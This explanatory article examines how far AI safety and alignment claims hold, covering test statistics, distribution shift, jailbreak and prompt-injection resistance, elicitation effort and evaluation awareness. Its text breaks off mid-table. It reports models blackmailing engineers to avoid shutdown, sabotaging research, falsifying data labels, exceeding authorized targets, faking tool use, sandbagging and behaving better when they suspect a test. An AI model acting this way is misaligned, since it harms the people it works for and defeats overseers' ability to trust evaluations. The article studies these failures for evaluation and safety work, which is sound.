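# Stating the domain of validity of alignment and safety claims about AI models

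## What a safety claim says and what it leaves out

A safety claim about an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a published assertion that the model is safe enough, lacks a dangerous ability, or behaves as intended. A safety claim about how a model tends to behave, rather than what it can do, is also called an alignment claim. "The model refuses harmful requests" is an example. Developers make safety claims when they release a model, and regulators, customers and researchers then act on them. The evidence usually comes from evaluations, which are tests that give a model many inputs and score what it does. Any set of tests covers only some inputs and settings, so the evidence supports the claim only under certain conditions, which are called the claim's domain of validity.

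Safety claims appear in several kinds of document. A developer publishes a system card with a model to report its tests and safeguards. A risk report is a developer's periodic argument about the level of catastrophic risk from its models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes this argument through numbered claims in its *Risk Report* (2026), including the claim that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument that uses evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already write safety cases. Interpretability papers study the computations inside a model. Buhl and colleagues expected safety cases to increasingly need evidence from inside the model, because a capable model may adjust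 its behaviour to pass a test.

### The five conditions

A number makes the example claim more precise. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's training to refuse. The figure alone isn't enough to predict how Astra will behave in a particular product next year, because that depends on the inputs, the elicitation effort, the model, the deployment context and the time period.

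The class of harmful requests is open-ended, but a test contains a finite sample that someone chose for a purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test set of conversations that the company's existing models were handling badly, and warns that error rates on it "are not representative of average production traffic". Such a score may understate how well the model does with everyday users, and it does not measure how the model handles kinds of harmful request that nobody thought to include. Error rates depend on the input distribution, which is the set of inputs a model receives, in a test or in use, and how often each kind occurs.

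Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Claims about refusals similarly depend on how hard the testers tried to break them. If a model resists 99% of single attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. The claim should therefore state the number of attempts. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attack tools, tested Astra against 1,810 attacks hidden in material that the model reads while working. OpenAI reports an estimated success rate across 15 attempts per scenario of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

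A safety claim needs to name the exact version of the model, because developers update models after release. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions and differ from the figures at launch. Academic authors often leave out more than the version. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of papers that evaluate AI, estimates that 52.5% of their abstracts generalize from a finding about a particular model to AI as a class (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%).

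Deployment context means the users, tools, permissions, safeguards and oversight around a model in use. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website than through its programming interface. The website adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that includes safety rules, and the tests through the interface used none. OpenAI ran its main refusal tests on Astra with the safeguards switched off, so those scores measure the model without the filters and monitoring that are in place when the public uses it.

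The last condition is the period the claim covers, because the argument for it can weaken within months even if the model does not change. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

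Anthropic's revision also involves the confidence attached to a claim. The five conditions define where a claim applies, while the confidence is how strongly the evidence supports it there. Anthropic states its confidence in words, calling unknown severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" but using only "somewhat unlikely" in one of the supporting claims. A developer with a fixed body of evidence can usually extend a claim to more settings by lowering its confidence, and vice versa.

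Other fields have long worked with limits of this kind. In automated driving, engineers list the conditions under which a system is designed to work safely and call them its operational design domain. For AI, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that regulators permit reliance on a result within the scope that its evidence supports. Its example is a system whose evidence supports one specific task, detecting a diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies the same limit to experiments with human participants. A well-run trial can establish that access to an AI system caused a difference, but researchers need separate evidence to draw conclusions about other populations, tasks, organisations or versions of the system.

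### "It can", "it cannot" and "it does not"

A missing condition weakens some kinds of claim more than others. "The model can find an unknown software flaw" means that at least one way of using the model succeeds, so a single success proves it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls such a result a lower bound on what the system can do, and adds that an ability seen in one context may not carry over to another. The model version also has to match the one tested. But no later test can undo the demonstration, so the claim holds with hardly any stated conditions.

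The claim that a model can do something is true if one attempt succeeds, but the claim that it cannot is true only if every possible attempt fails, whatever the prompt, tools, number of tries or extra training. Testers can make only a finite number of attempts, and the claim also covers methods that nobody has invented yet. On a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, for example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. With a new scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts), the same model exploited 71% on a single try and 100% when allowed several.

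Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on what a model can do. That is right if the claim sets no limits on who is trying or what resources they have. A claim such as "nobody with less than this much money, skill and access can get the model to do it" covers far fewer attempts, and testers who are better equipped than the people they worry about can test those fairly well. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for misuse by humans, though they thought the evaluations of 2024 fell short. They reject it for a misaligned model acting on its own, since such a model might use its abilities better than any human tester could.

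The claim that a model "does not" behave badly covers every input it might receive, in every context. Statistics can partly support such a claim. If testers see no failures in *n* independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task with a prompt that explained the harm inaccurate data would do. Astra falsified no data labels in 20,000 runs, which puts the rate under about 0.015%. In 10,000 runs without the explanation, Astra falsified labels 17 times, a rate of 0.17%. The 0.015% bound was therefore sound for the prompt with the explanation but did not extend to the prompt without it.

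Larger changes of setting can matter more. OpenAI placed honeypots, tempting targets outside the assigned task, in a set of very difficult hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of cases at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra never did. OpenAI states that this result "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary in real-world settings". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did observe violations in another simulation of hard hacking challenges, where internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside its task in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI could not tell how much of this behavior was due to the model suspecting a simulation. This uncertainty about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition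 that it is being tested, applies to good results as well as bad ones. Barnett and Thiergart argued in 2024 that honeypots can demonstrate misalignment but never provide robust evidence of alignment.

### From a score to a judgement

Every result so far is descriptive, meaning that it reports the share of cases in which a model did something. "Safe enough to release" is a normative conclusion, which does not follow from a score alone. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) offers a working rule that counts a claim as normative if a paper's abstract, conclusion or policy implications argue for a deployment decision, or argue that a threshold has been crossed or a safeguard is adequate. It proposes that researchers list every such claim and its scope in a "claim inventory".

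Vishwarupe and colleagues use the example "Our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench", a standard test of refusals. They find that developers typically withhold the prompts, leave out the instructions to raters and give no reason for the threshold. Omitting the reason does the most harm, because whether a 6% failure rate is tolerable depends on what the failures would enable, how many people send such requests and how many of the failures other safeguards would catch. Readers who agree on the 94% figure can't use it alone to settle a disagreement about whether to release the model.

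Developers know about this gap. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. Inferring more than a test measured can be a mistake even when the test is good. Batalis, a biochemist, points out in *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026) that a test may validly show that a model is good at spotting errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, but this is not direct evidence that the model can help someone troubleshoot a failed experiment.

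In its *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published on the day Astra launched, OpenAI called the model "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". Part of the evidence was a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company, in which an automated monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The unstated step from those counts to "better aligned" assumes that the monitor catches what matters, that the tasks resemble other uses, and that Astra's good behaviour wasn't the result of noticing the test. OpenAI addresses some of this in the system card. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, against 2.8% for Sol, but the gap in severe flags persisted in cases where neither model voiced any. The company also describes the simulation as a signal about risk inside OpenAI, where the tasks came from, more than a measure of safety outside it. The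 current version of the card's summary includes a sentence pointing to the limitations that evaluation awareness introduces, which the launch-day text lacked.

"Better aligned" is only a comparison. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI writes that it is confident in deploying Astra to the public because Astra respects security and safety restrictions more than Sol does. This assumes that a model which respects restrictions more often than its predecessor respects them often enough. That may well be true, particularly with the monitoring OpenAI added, but a comparison with Sol cannot establish it.

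### The call to declare and justify

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) listed overtrust in evaluations among the method's limitations, along with unknown threats and factors beyond the AI system itself. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) turned such caveats into a demand on developers. It began from the usual procedure, in which evaluators identify how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to do them. If the model fails, they infer that it probably lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to deploy.

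For an existing model, Barnett and Thiergart argue, that inference needs three assumptions:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm.
- The proxy tasks are valid, meaning that a model which fails the proxy must also fail the real task. An unforeseen shortcut to the real task would break this.
- The evaluators have drawn out the model's abilities adequately.

Forecasts about future models require seven more assumptions. Developers watch for precursor capabilities, weaker abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. They must assume that they have covered the threats relevant to the next models, that their proxies measure the precursors, that the dangerous abilities require those precursors, and that testers can elicit the precursors. They must also assume that the gap in computing power between the emergence of the precursors and of the dangerous abilities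 is large enough for periodic tests to catch the precursors in time. Finally, they must assume that they can track everything that raises capability and use it to make accurate forecasts.

Barnett and Thiergart judged that developers could not justify many of these assumptions at the time. They were least pessimistic about misuse, where testers can have advantages over attackers, such as being able to retrain the model. For models acting autonomously, they saw no clear way to justify the assumption that testing had elicited the model's full capabilities, and they noted that capability forecasts had no track record. They proposed that regulation require developers to publish their assumptions and justifications, as far as safety allows, for review by outside experts, and that it halt development where the justifications are inadequate. Without justification, they wrote, nobody should draw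 inferences about a model's capabilities "beyond the specific tests", which limits the domain of validity to those tests.

This rule is strict, and not everyone at the time would have gone so far. A month earlier, Buhl and colleagues thought it plausible that existing techniques were adequate for the systems of 2024, though they too wanted the assumptions in writing. They also predicted that arguments from inability would stop working as models crossed successive danger thresholds. This has happened in cybersecurity. OpenAI reports that Astra meets the "Critical" level in its own framework, so the case for releasing it rests on safeguards and on what the model tends not to do. The list in *Declare and Justify* fits that situation less well because it was written for inability claims. It covers elicitation and the step from one model to the next in detail, but hardly covers deployment context.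 A developer who claims that a model does not misbehave also has to defend the assumptions that the test inputs resemble the inputs in use and that the model acts the same way when it does not suspect a test.

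## Tested inputs and the inputs met in use

### The bound from a clean test

Suppose a model fails on an unknown share *p* of inputs, and testers draw *n* inputs independently at random. The chance that none of them produces a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the testers see no failures, they can rule out any value of *p* that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The largest remaining value solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This bound is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

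With 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.0003. A product that people use a million times a day could then fail 300 times a day without contradicting the tests. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about three million clean tests. Großmann (2026) uses this kind of arithmetic in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* to argue that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough. How much this matters depends on the kind of failure, since 300 deleted databases a day are far more serious than 300 rude replies.

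The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If their grader catches a share *s* of failures, the bound rises to 3/(*sn*), so missing half of them raises the bound from 300 failures a day to 600. The grader is often another model. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, compared one such grader, Claude Opus 4.5, with human raters on 50 conversations, 30 of which were borderline. The grader and the humans chose the same category (pass, borderline or fail) 70% of the time.

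A test set of 10,000 prompts may also contain far fewer than 10,000 independent samples. In a passage from the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic explains that a suite of tests for blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios. If a model behaves the same way in every variant of a scenario, such a suite provides only three independent samples. If the model passed every test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate across scenarios of that kind would then be 63% (1 − 0.05^(1/3)).

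In most test sets, the outcomes for variants of the same scenario are partly correlated. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of prompts, *n*, by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variants per scenario and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two variants. With 100 scenarios, 100 variants of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 prompts carry about as much information as 198 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to about 1.5%. Repeating a single prompt also gives limited evidence about other prompts. Apollo Research ran its data-labelling task 20,000 times without a failure, which bounded the failure rate for one prompt, but the rate was higher when the prompt changed.

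### When the inputs change

Real users' inputs follow a different distribution from the test's. Let *r* be the failure rate on the test distribution, which 3/*n* bounds. Suppose that a fraction *e* of inputs in use could never have been drawn by the test, and that each of the others is at most *w* times as likely in use as in the test. Failures on those other inputs add at most *wr* to the failure rate in use. The test gives no information about the fraction *e*, so in the worst case all of those inputs fail and add *e*. The failure rate in use is therefore at most *wr* + *e*.

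With *w* = 10, *e* = 0.01 and the same 10,000 clean tests, the tested kinds of input add at most 10 × 0.0003 = 0.003 to the failure rate and the untested kinds add at most 0.01, for a total of 0.013. At a million uses a day, that allows up to 13,000 failures instead of 300, and 10,000 of them come from the 1% of use that the tests didn't cover. Ten times as many such tests would lower the total only to 0.0103, and no number of them could lower it below 0.01. Testers gain more by finding the uses missing from the test set and adding them.

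The bound is pessimistic, because a model rarely fails on every unfamiliar input. If the failure rate on untested inputs is at most *q*, the last term shrinks from *e* to *eq*, and with *q* = 0.1 the total in the example falls to 0.004. Anyone who says that a model's good behaviour "generalizes" is claiming that *q* is small. This claim needs separate evidence, because the clean test did not include those inputs.

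Developers can estimate parts of *e*, such as the share of conversations in a language or with a tool that no test included, but they cannot list every input that people might send. Großmann cites a proof by Agarwal (2026) that finite observations cannot, in general, certify an alignment property over an open-ended set of inputs. The proof concerns the worst case, and Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives can be achieved under restricted conditions. Restricting what a product accepts can reduce *e* without more tests.

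### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Even a correct value for *wr* + *e* is an average over the inputs that arrive, but an attacker searches for one input that works and then sends it repeatedly. Suppose one message in a billion gets past a model's training to refuse. Ordinary users will almost never write it, and 10,000 random tests will almost certainly miss it. For an attacker who has found it, the failure rate is 100%, and the value of *w* for that message is a billion, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

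A claim that a model resists attackers has to state how many attempts they made, what methods they used and what access they had. In its tests of multi-message jailbreaks, OpenAI gives the attacker *n* attempts and counts GPT-6 Astra as successful only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all of them. This measures the worst case only among the attacks tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how results can vary between sets of prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads through a tool. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 100% of the known attacks on connectors, the links between ChatGPT and other services. It resisted 91.0% of stronger attacks on search and function-calling that had largely the same format.

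Developers can check whether a model's resistance to jailbreaks extends to unfamiliar attackers by leaving some attackers' prompts out of the training data. Half of OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts for Astra came from an attacker model whose prompts had not been used in training. A score against unfamiliar attackers is better evidence than a score against familiar ones, although people who attack a released model may use methods unlike either. The prompt set is less suited to comparing models, because the attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI therefore expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to score lower.

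Difficult prompts are also a poor guide to average behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) examined 13 cases in which the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between OpenAI models. OpenAI's standard tests, built from production prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, predicted the direction of the change in 7 of the 13. Replaying ordinary conversations with the new model predicted it in 12. A developer therefore needs separate evidence for the claim that attackers will rarely succeed and the claim that ordinary users will rarely see a failure.

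### Training on cases like the test

The most direct evidence on whether good behaviour carries over comes from Anthropic. In 2025 the company placed models in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this behaviour in Claude 4 largely to a gap in its safety training. That training was nearly all chat, while in the dilemmas the model acted on its own using tools. Chat training had been enough for models that people mainly used for chat. Small details of the input also mattered. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

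To reduce misbehaviour, Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the tests and kept examples in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these examples reduced its average misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with a larger training set.

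On the test, the problem had almost disappeared, but separate automated audits, which look for a wider range of misbehaviour, did not show a corresponding improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. It trained on such dilemmas and reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. In the notation above, the training lowered *r* but barely changed *q*. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes the test worse at detecting misalignment without doing much to reduce misalignment in general.

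Other training did carry over. In one dataset, a user, not the model, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. This data looks quite different from the test, yet training on 3 million tokens of it (words or parts of words) matched the result from about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the audits. These results depended on the quality of the answers. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehaviour rate rose to 19%.

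In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary chat training also helped a little, even though the tools were of no use for the tasks.

These results show that *q* depends on how a developer trained the model and cannot be determined from the test score alone. They come mainly from Anthropic's mid-sized and small models. Kutasov and colleagues say that Opus 4.5's 0% score on the dilemmas describes its performance on the current tests and does not guarantee safety in all situations. To judge how far a score applies beyond the test, a reader needs to know how closely the test resembles the training data. OpenAI revised its system card for Astra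 six days after release to clarify this, including which alignment evaluations it had built after training.

Petrova and Burden offer some evidence for a more optimistic view. They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios in six categories, including honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of human control. Models that did well in one category tended to do well in the others, which suggests a general factor like the one psychologists find in human intelligence tests. Behaviour related to self-preservation was an exception. This correlation helps a customer predict which of two models will behave better in an untested category, but it does not bound the failure rate there, and even the best model failed about 10% of the scenarios. In addition, no developer had trained the 24 models on the test's scenarios, and the Anthropic experiments show how such training can break the link between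 one score and the rest.

### How evaluation awareness affects the evidence

Test results support a claim about use only if the model would behave the same way in use. Evaluation awareness breaks this assumption, because a model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason. The model is still responding to its input, which includes the cues that reveal the test. If every test contains such a cue and no real use does, all real use lies outside the tested inputs. In that case *e* is 1, and the results don't support a claim about use, however many tests the model passes.

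Researchers measure evaluation awareness in several ways:

- They show a conversation to a model and ask whether it is a test. This measures whether a model can tell, and not whether it considered the question while working.
- They search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested.
- They search the reasoning for metagaming, which OpenAI defines broadly as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario itself. A model that wonders how a grader will score its code is metagaming even if it suspects no test of its alignment.
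- They look for internal signals. Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise test-like inputs from the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. Probes can pick up awareness that the model never writes down.

Williams and colleagues applied the first three measures to GPT-5.2, with these results:

| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
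|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Its results give a rough idea of how badly the bound can fail. It classified about 95% of real conversations as real, but only about one in 10,000 of the scheming tests. Unless most real use lies outside the tests altogether, *w* must therefore be in the thousands. Multiplying a *w* that large by a test failure rate of 0.0003 gives an upper bound above 100%.

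A model can recognise a test without acting on that knowledge, and the table shows how far the measures diverge. GPT-5.2 could identify every SWE-Bench task as a test but never mentioned being tested while working on an alignment test. Recognising a coding test may also do little to distort a measurement of coding ability. The problem is greater in alignment tests, where Williams and colleagues' monitor more often judged that awareness of the test had affected the model's decisions.

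### Suppressing the awareness

Researchers can test whether the internal signal affects behaviour by changing it. They compare the model's activations on inputs that look like tests with its activations on inputs that look like real use, and derive a direction from the difference. In a technique called steering, they add or subtract a multiple of this direction while the model runs, which makes the model treat its input as more or less test-like. If misbehaviour rises when the signal is weaker, the ordinary test result was too favourable.

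*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports such an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Steering at three layers reduced the model's ability to tell tests from real use. Steering in random directions did not have this effect, so general disruption of the model is unlikely to explain it, although accuracy on general tasks fell modestly. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Hua and colleagues (2025) found that steering weakened evaluation-aware behaviour and moved the model's outputs towards those it gives in deployment. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on inhibiting the same kind of signal.

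An experiment in the opposite direction supports the same conclusion. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), whom Großmann cites, trained models further on texts that describe evaluation procedures, but not on how to respond to harmful prompts. This training made the models refuse such prompts more often on safety benchmarks.

A model may represent "this is a test" in more than one way, so steering that suppresses one representation may leave others intact. Steering also reduces general accuracy, so a change in behaviour may come partly from the model being less competent. Developers can report the failure rate with and without steering. A large gap would be strong evidence against the score without steering, while a small gap is weaker evidence in its favour.

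### Rates in the 2026 system cards

Published rates of evaluation awareness depend on the test as well as the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports that Apollo Research found stated awareness of an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples. AISI tested whether the same model would sabotage AI safety research and found awareness in 3.2% of samples in one evaluation and 9% in another. AISI confirmed no sabotage in the first, but it treats the awareness as a limit on how far that result extends to real use. Because the rate varies by test, a developer needs to report it for each test that supports a claim.

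Apollo's figure was 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5, an intermediate version saved during development, and 16% for Sol. OpenAI cautions that the drop could mean either that Sol was less aware of being tested or that its awareness had become harder for evaluators to see. This caveat should be taken seriously because, in OpenAI's own measurements, Sol engaged in slightly more metagaming than GPT-5.5 at matched levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI also tracks metagaming during training because a model may stop writing such reasoning down in a readable form.

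A model that suspects it is being tested can distort the result in either direction. In one of Apollo's assessments of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), Sol completely misread the purpose of the evaluation in about 70% of samples. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly may avoid behaviour that nobody was measuring. It may also act carelessly because it believes nothing in the scenario is real, which would make it look worse than it is.

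Checking a model's text for statements that it may be in a test can miss cases where the model suspects this without saying so. The web page *Evaluation Awareness* reports that internal signals suggested Claude Mythos Preview privately considered it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural suite. A breakdown by turn found awareness only in the internal signals in 6.5% of turns, only in the text in 0.8%, and in both in 0.3%, with a further 9.4% unclear. Discarding every turn with spoken awareness would therefore remove 1.1% of turns and keep the 6.5% in which awareness appeared only in the internal signals. Among later models, Anthropic describes the rates of awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized", and it found significantly more spoken awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in prior models.

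Evaluators do not agree on how much awareness makes a test unusable. Anthropic considered the 29% figure for Mythos Preview low enough that, together with other evidence, it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's behaviour in unusual cases. It had withheld the full results of the three-scenario suite for Haiku 4.5 because the model so often showed that it recognised the tests, and it left some newer Claude models out of a risk report partly for similar reasons. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to give any alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model voiced its awareness so often that the evaluations were unreliable.

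Astra's clean results have prompted the same dispute. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, objects that the honeypot test behind OpenAI's main alignment evidence was contrived, and that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the instances. Given that figure, OpenAI cannot treat the runs as ordinary samples of Astra's behaviour in use. The figure does not prove that Astra behaved well because it recognized the honeypot, since a model solving a hacking benchmark has other reasons to think about its score.

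### Realistic tests

One remedy is to write tests that more closely resemble real use. Petrova and Burden had people rate 100 of their scenarios for realism, and the average was 4.10 out of 5. Plausibility scored lowest, at 3.86, partly because some scenarios were deliberate attacks. Human ratings help remove absurd scenarios, but a model may detect cues that people overlook. Williams and colleagues' detector identified nearly all the conventional tests, including private ones that should not have been in any model's training data.

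Testers can also have a model judge the realism. This is especially useful for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls during a task. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. A GPT-5.4-based judge then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. After the simulator gained access to the original conversation, the matching code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

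That result holds for one judge and one set of tasks. When OpenAI simulated coding work for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Sol as the judge, the simulated version won 42% of the time. Astra also voiced evaluation awareness more often than Sol did in its simulated coding tasks. A simulation realistic enough for one model may not be realistic enough for the next, so developers have to repeat the check with each release.

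### Replayed traffic

A second remedy is to test a new model on real conversations. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader counts the failures to forecast how often the new model will fail in use. After release, the developer checks the forecast by applying the same grader to real conversations with the new model. Because the inputs come from real use, this method reduces the mismatch in frequency (*w*) and the share of use that the test leaves out (*e*).

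Across 60 combinations of a model and a type of misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but that the largest errors were much bigger. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2. Over all 20 types of misbehaviour, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as the model before it. They were better for the types whose rates had changed most, which developers most need to know about.

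Williams and colleagues also separated the error caused by changed inputs from the error caused by an imperfect simulation. They had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from the period of GPT-5.2 and conversations from its own period. The change in inputs altered the failure rates by at most a factor of about 2.5, and the larger errors came from the simulation. This is one of the few measurements of the effect of changed inputs, but it applies to successive releases of a similar chat product, and Williams and colleagues warn against extending it to a sudden change in what a model can do. The average error was larger with older inputs, at a factor of 2.44 for WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic.

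Replay also brought evaluation awareness close to the level in real use, as the table shows. However, those figures come from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations. Before a release, the earlier replies in each conversation come from an older model, and a capable new model might notice. OpenAI found very little metagaming when GPT-5.6 Sol continued GPT-5.5's conversations. This is reassuring about the model's written reasoning, but it does not show whether the model could tell the difference if asked, or whether its internal signals changed.

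The replayed sample in Williams and colleagues' main study left out business accounts, API use, conversations with file attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A low forecast is weak evidence about those uses. The method also replays only a single reply, so it can miss problems that develop over several turns with the new model. Attacks appear in the sample only as often as they did in past use, and they use methods aimed at the old model.

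Samples of real conversations can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, or 3/*n* for a sample of *n* = 100,000 conversations. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Finding it usually takes a test aimed at that failure, and models recognise conventional tests of this kind most easily. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from the real conversations in which serious failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. This would keep the inputs realistic, but it cannot find a failure that only a new ability or tool makes possible, because none of the old conversations would provoke it.

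## Elicitation effort and claims that a model cannot do something

Replaying old conversations cannot reveal an ability that no past user tried to elicit. To look for such an ability, testers give the model a task that requires it and see whether the model succeeds. A failure is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability only if the testers tried hard to elicit it.

### What effort consists of

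Much of the elicitation effort goes into the set-up around the model. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) lists the common techniques. Testers can prompt the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, generate several answers and pick the best, or have several copies of the model criticise each other's work. AISI points to research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A fault in the set-up can also make a capable model fail. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025), AISI's review of 6,390 transcripts of its own tests, reports tool faults and refusals among the quality problems.

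Tests score a refusal as a failure, but a refusal is not evidence that the model lacks the ability. A model trained to decline dangerous requests may fail a test of a dangerous ability without attempting it, while someone determined to misuse the model might find a jailbreak. Developers therefore sometimes give evaluators a version of the model that does not refuse. However, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) warns that training a model out of explicit refusals could leave it underperforming in less visible ways.

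The number of attempts matters when testing abilities, as it does for jailbreaks, because success on a hard task depends partly on chance. By the same formula as for clean tests, six failures in six runs rule out only success rates above 39%. Evaluators often make five or six runs per task, so failure on a single task is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, though failures across many similar tasks are stronger evidence.

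Computing budgets are usually counted in tokens, which include everything the model reads and writes during a run. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gains in points. The first is the gain from raising the budget from the top of the usual range to the tested limit, and the second is the gain from the first submission to the best one. The two gains overlap because submitting again also uses tokens.

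| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
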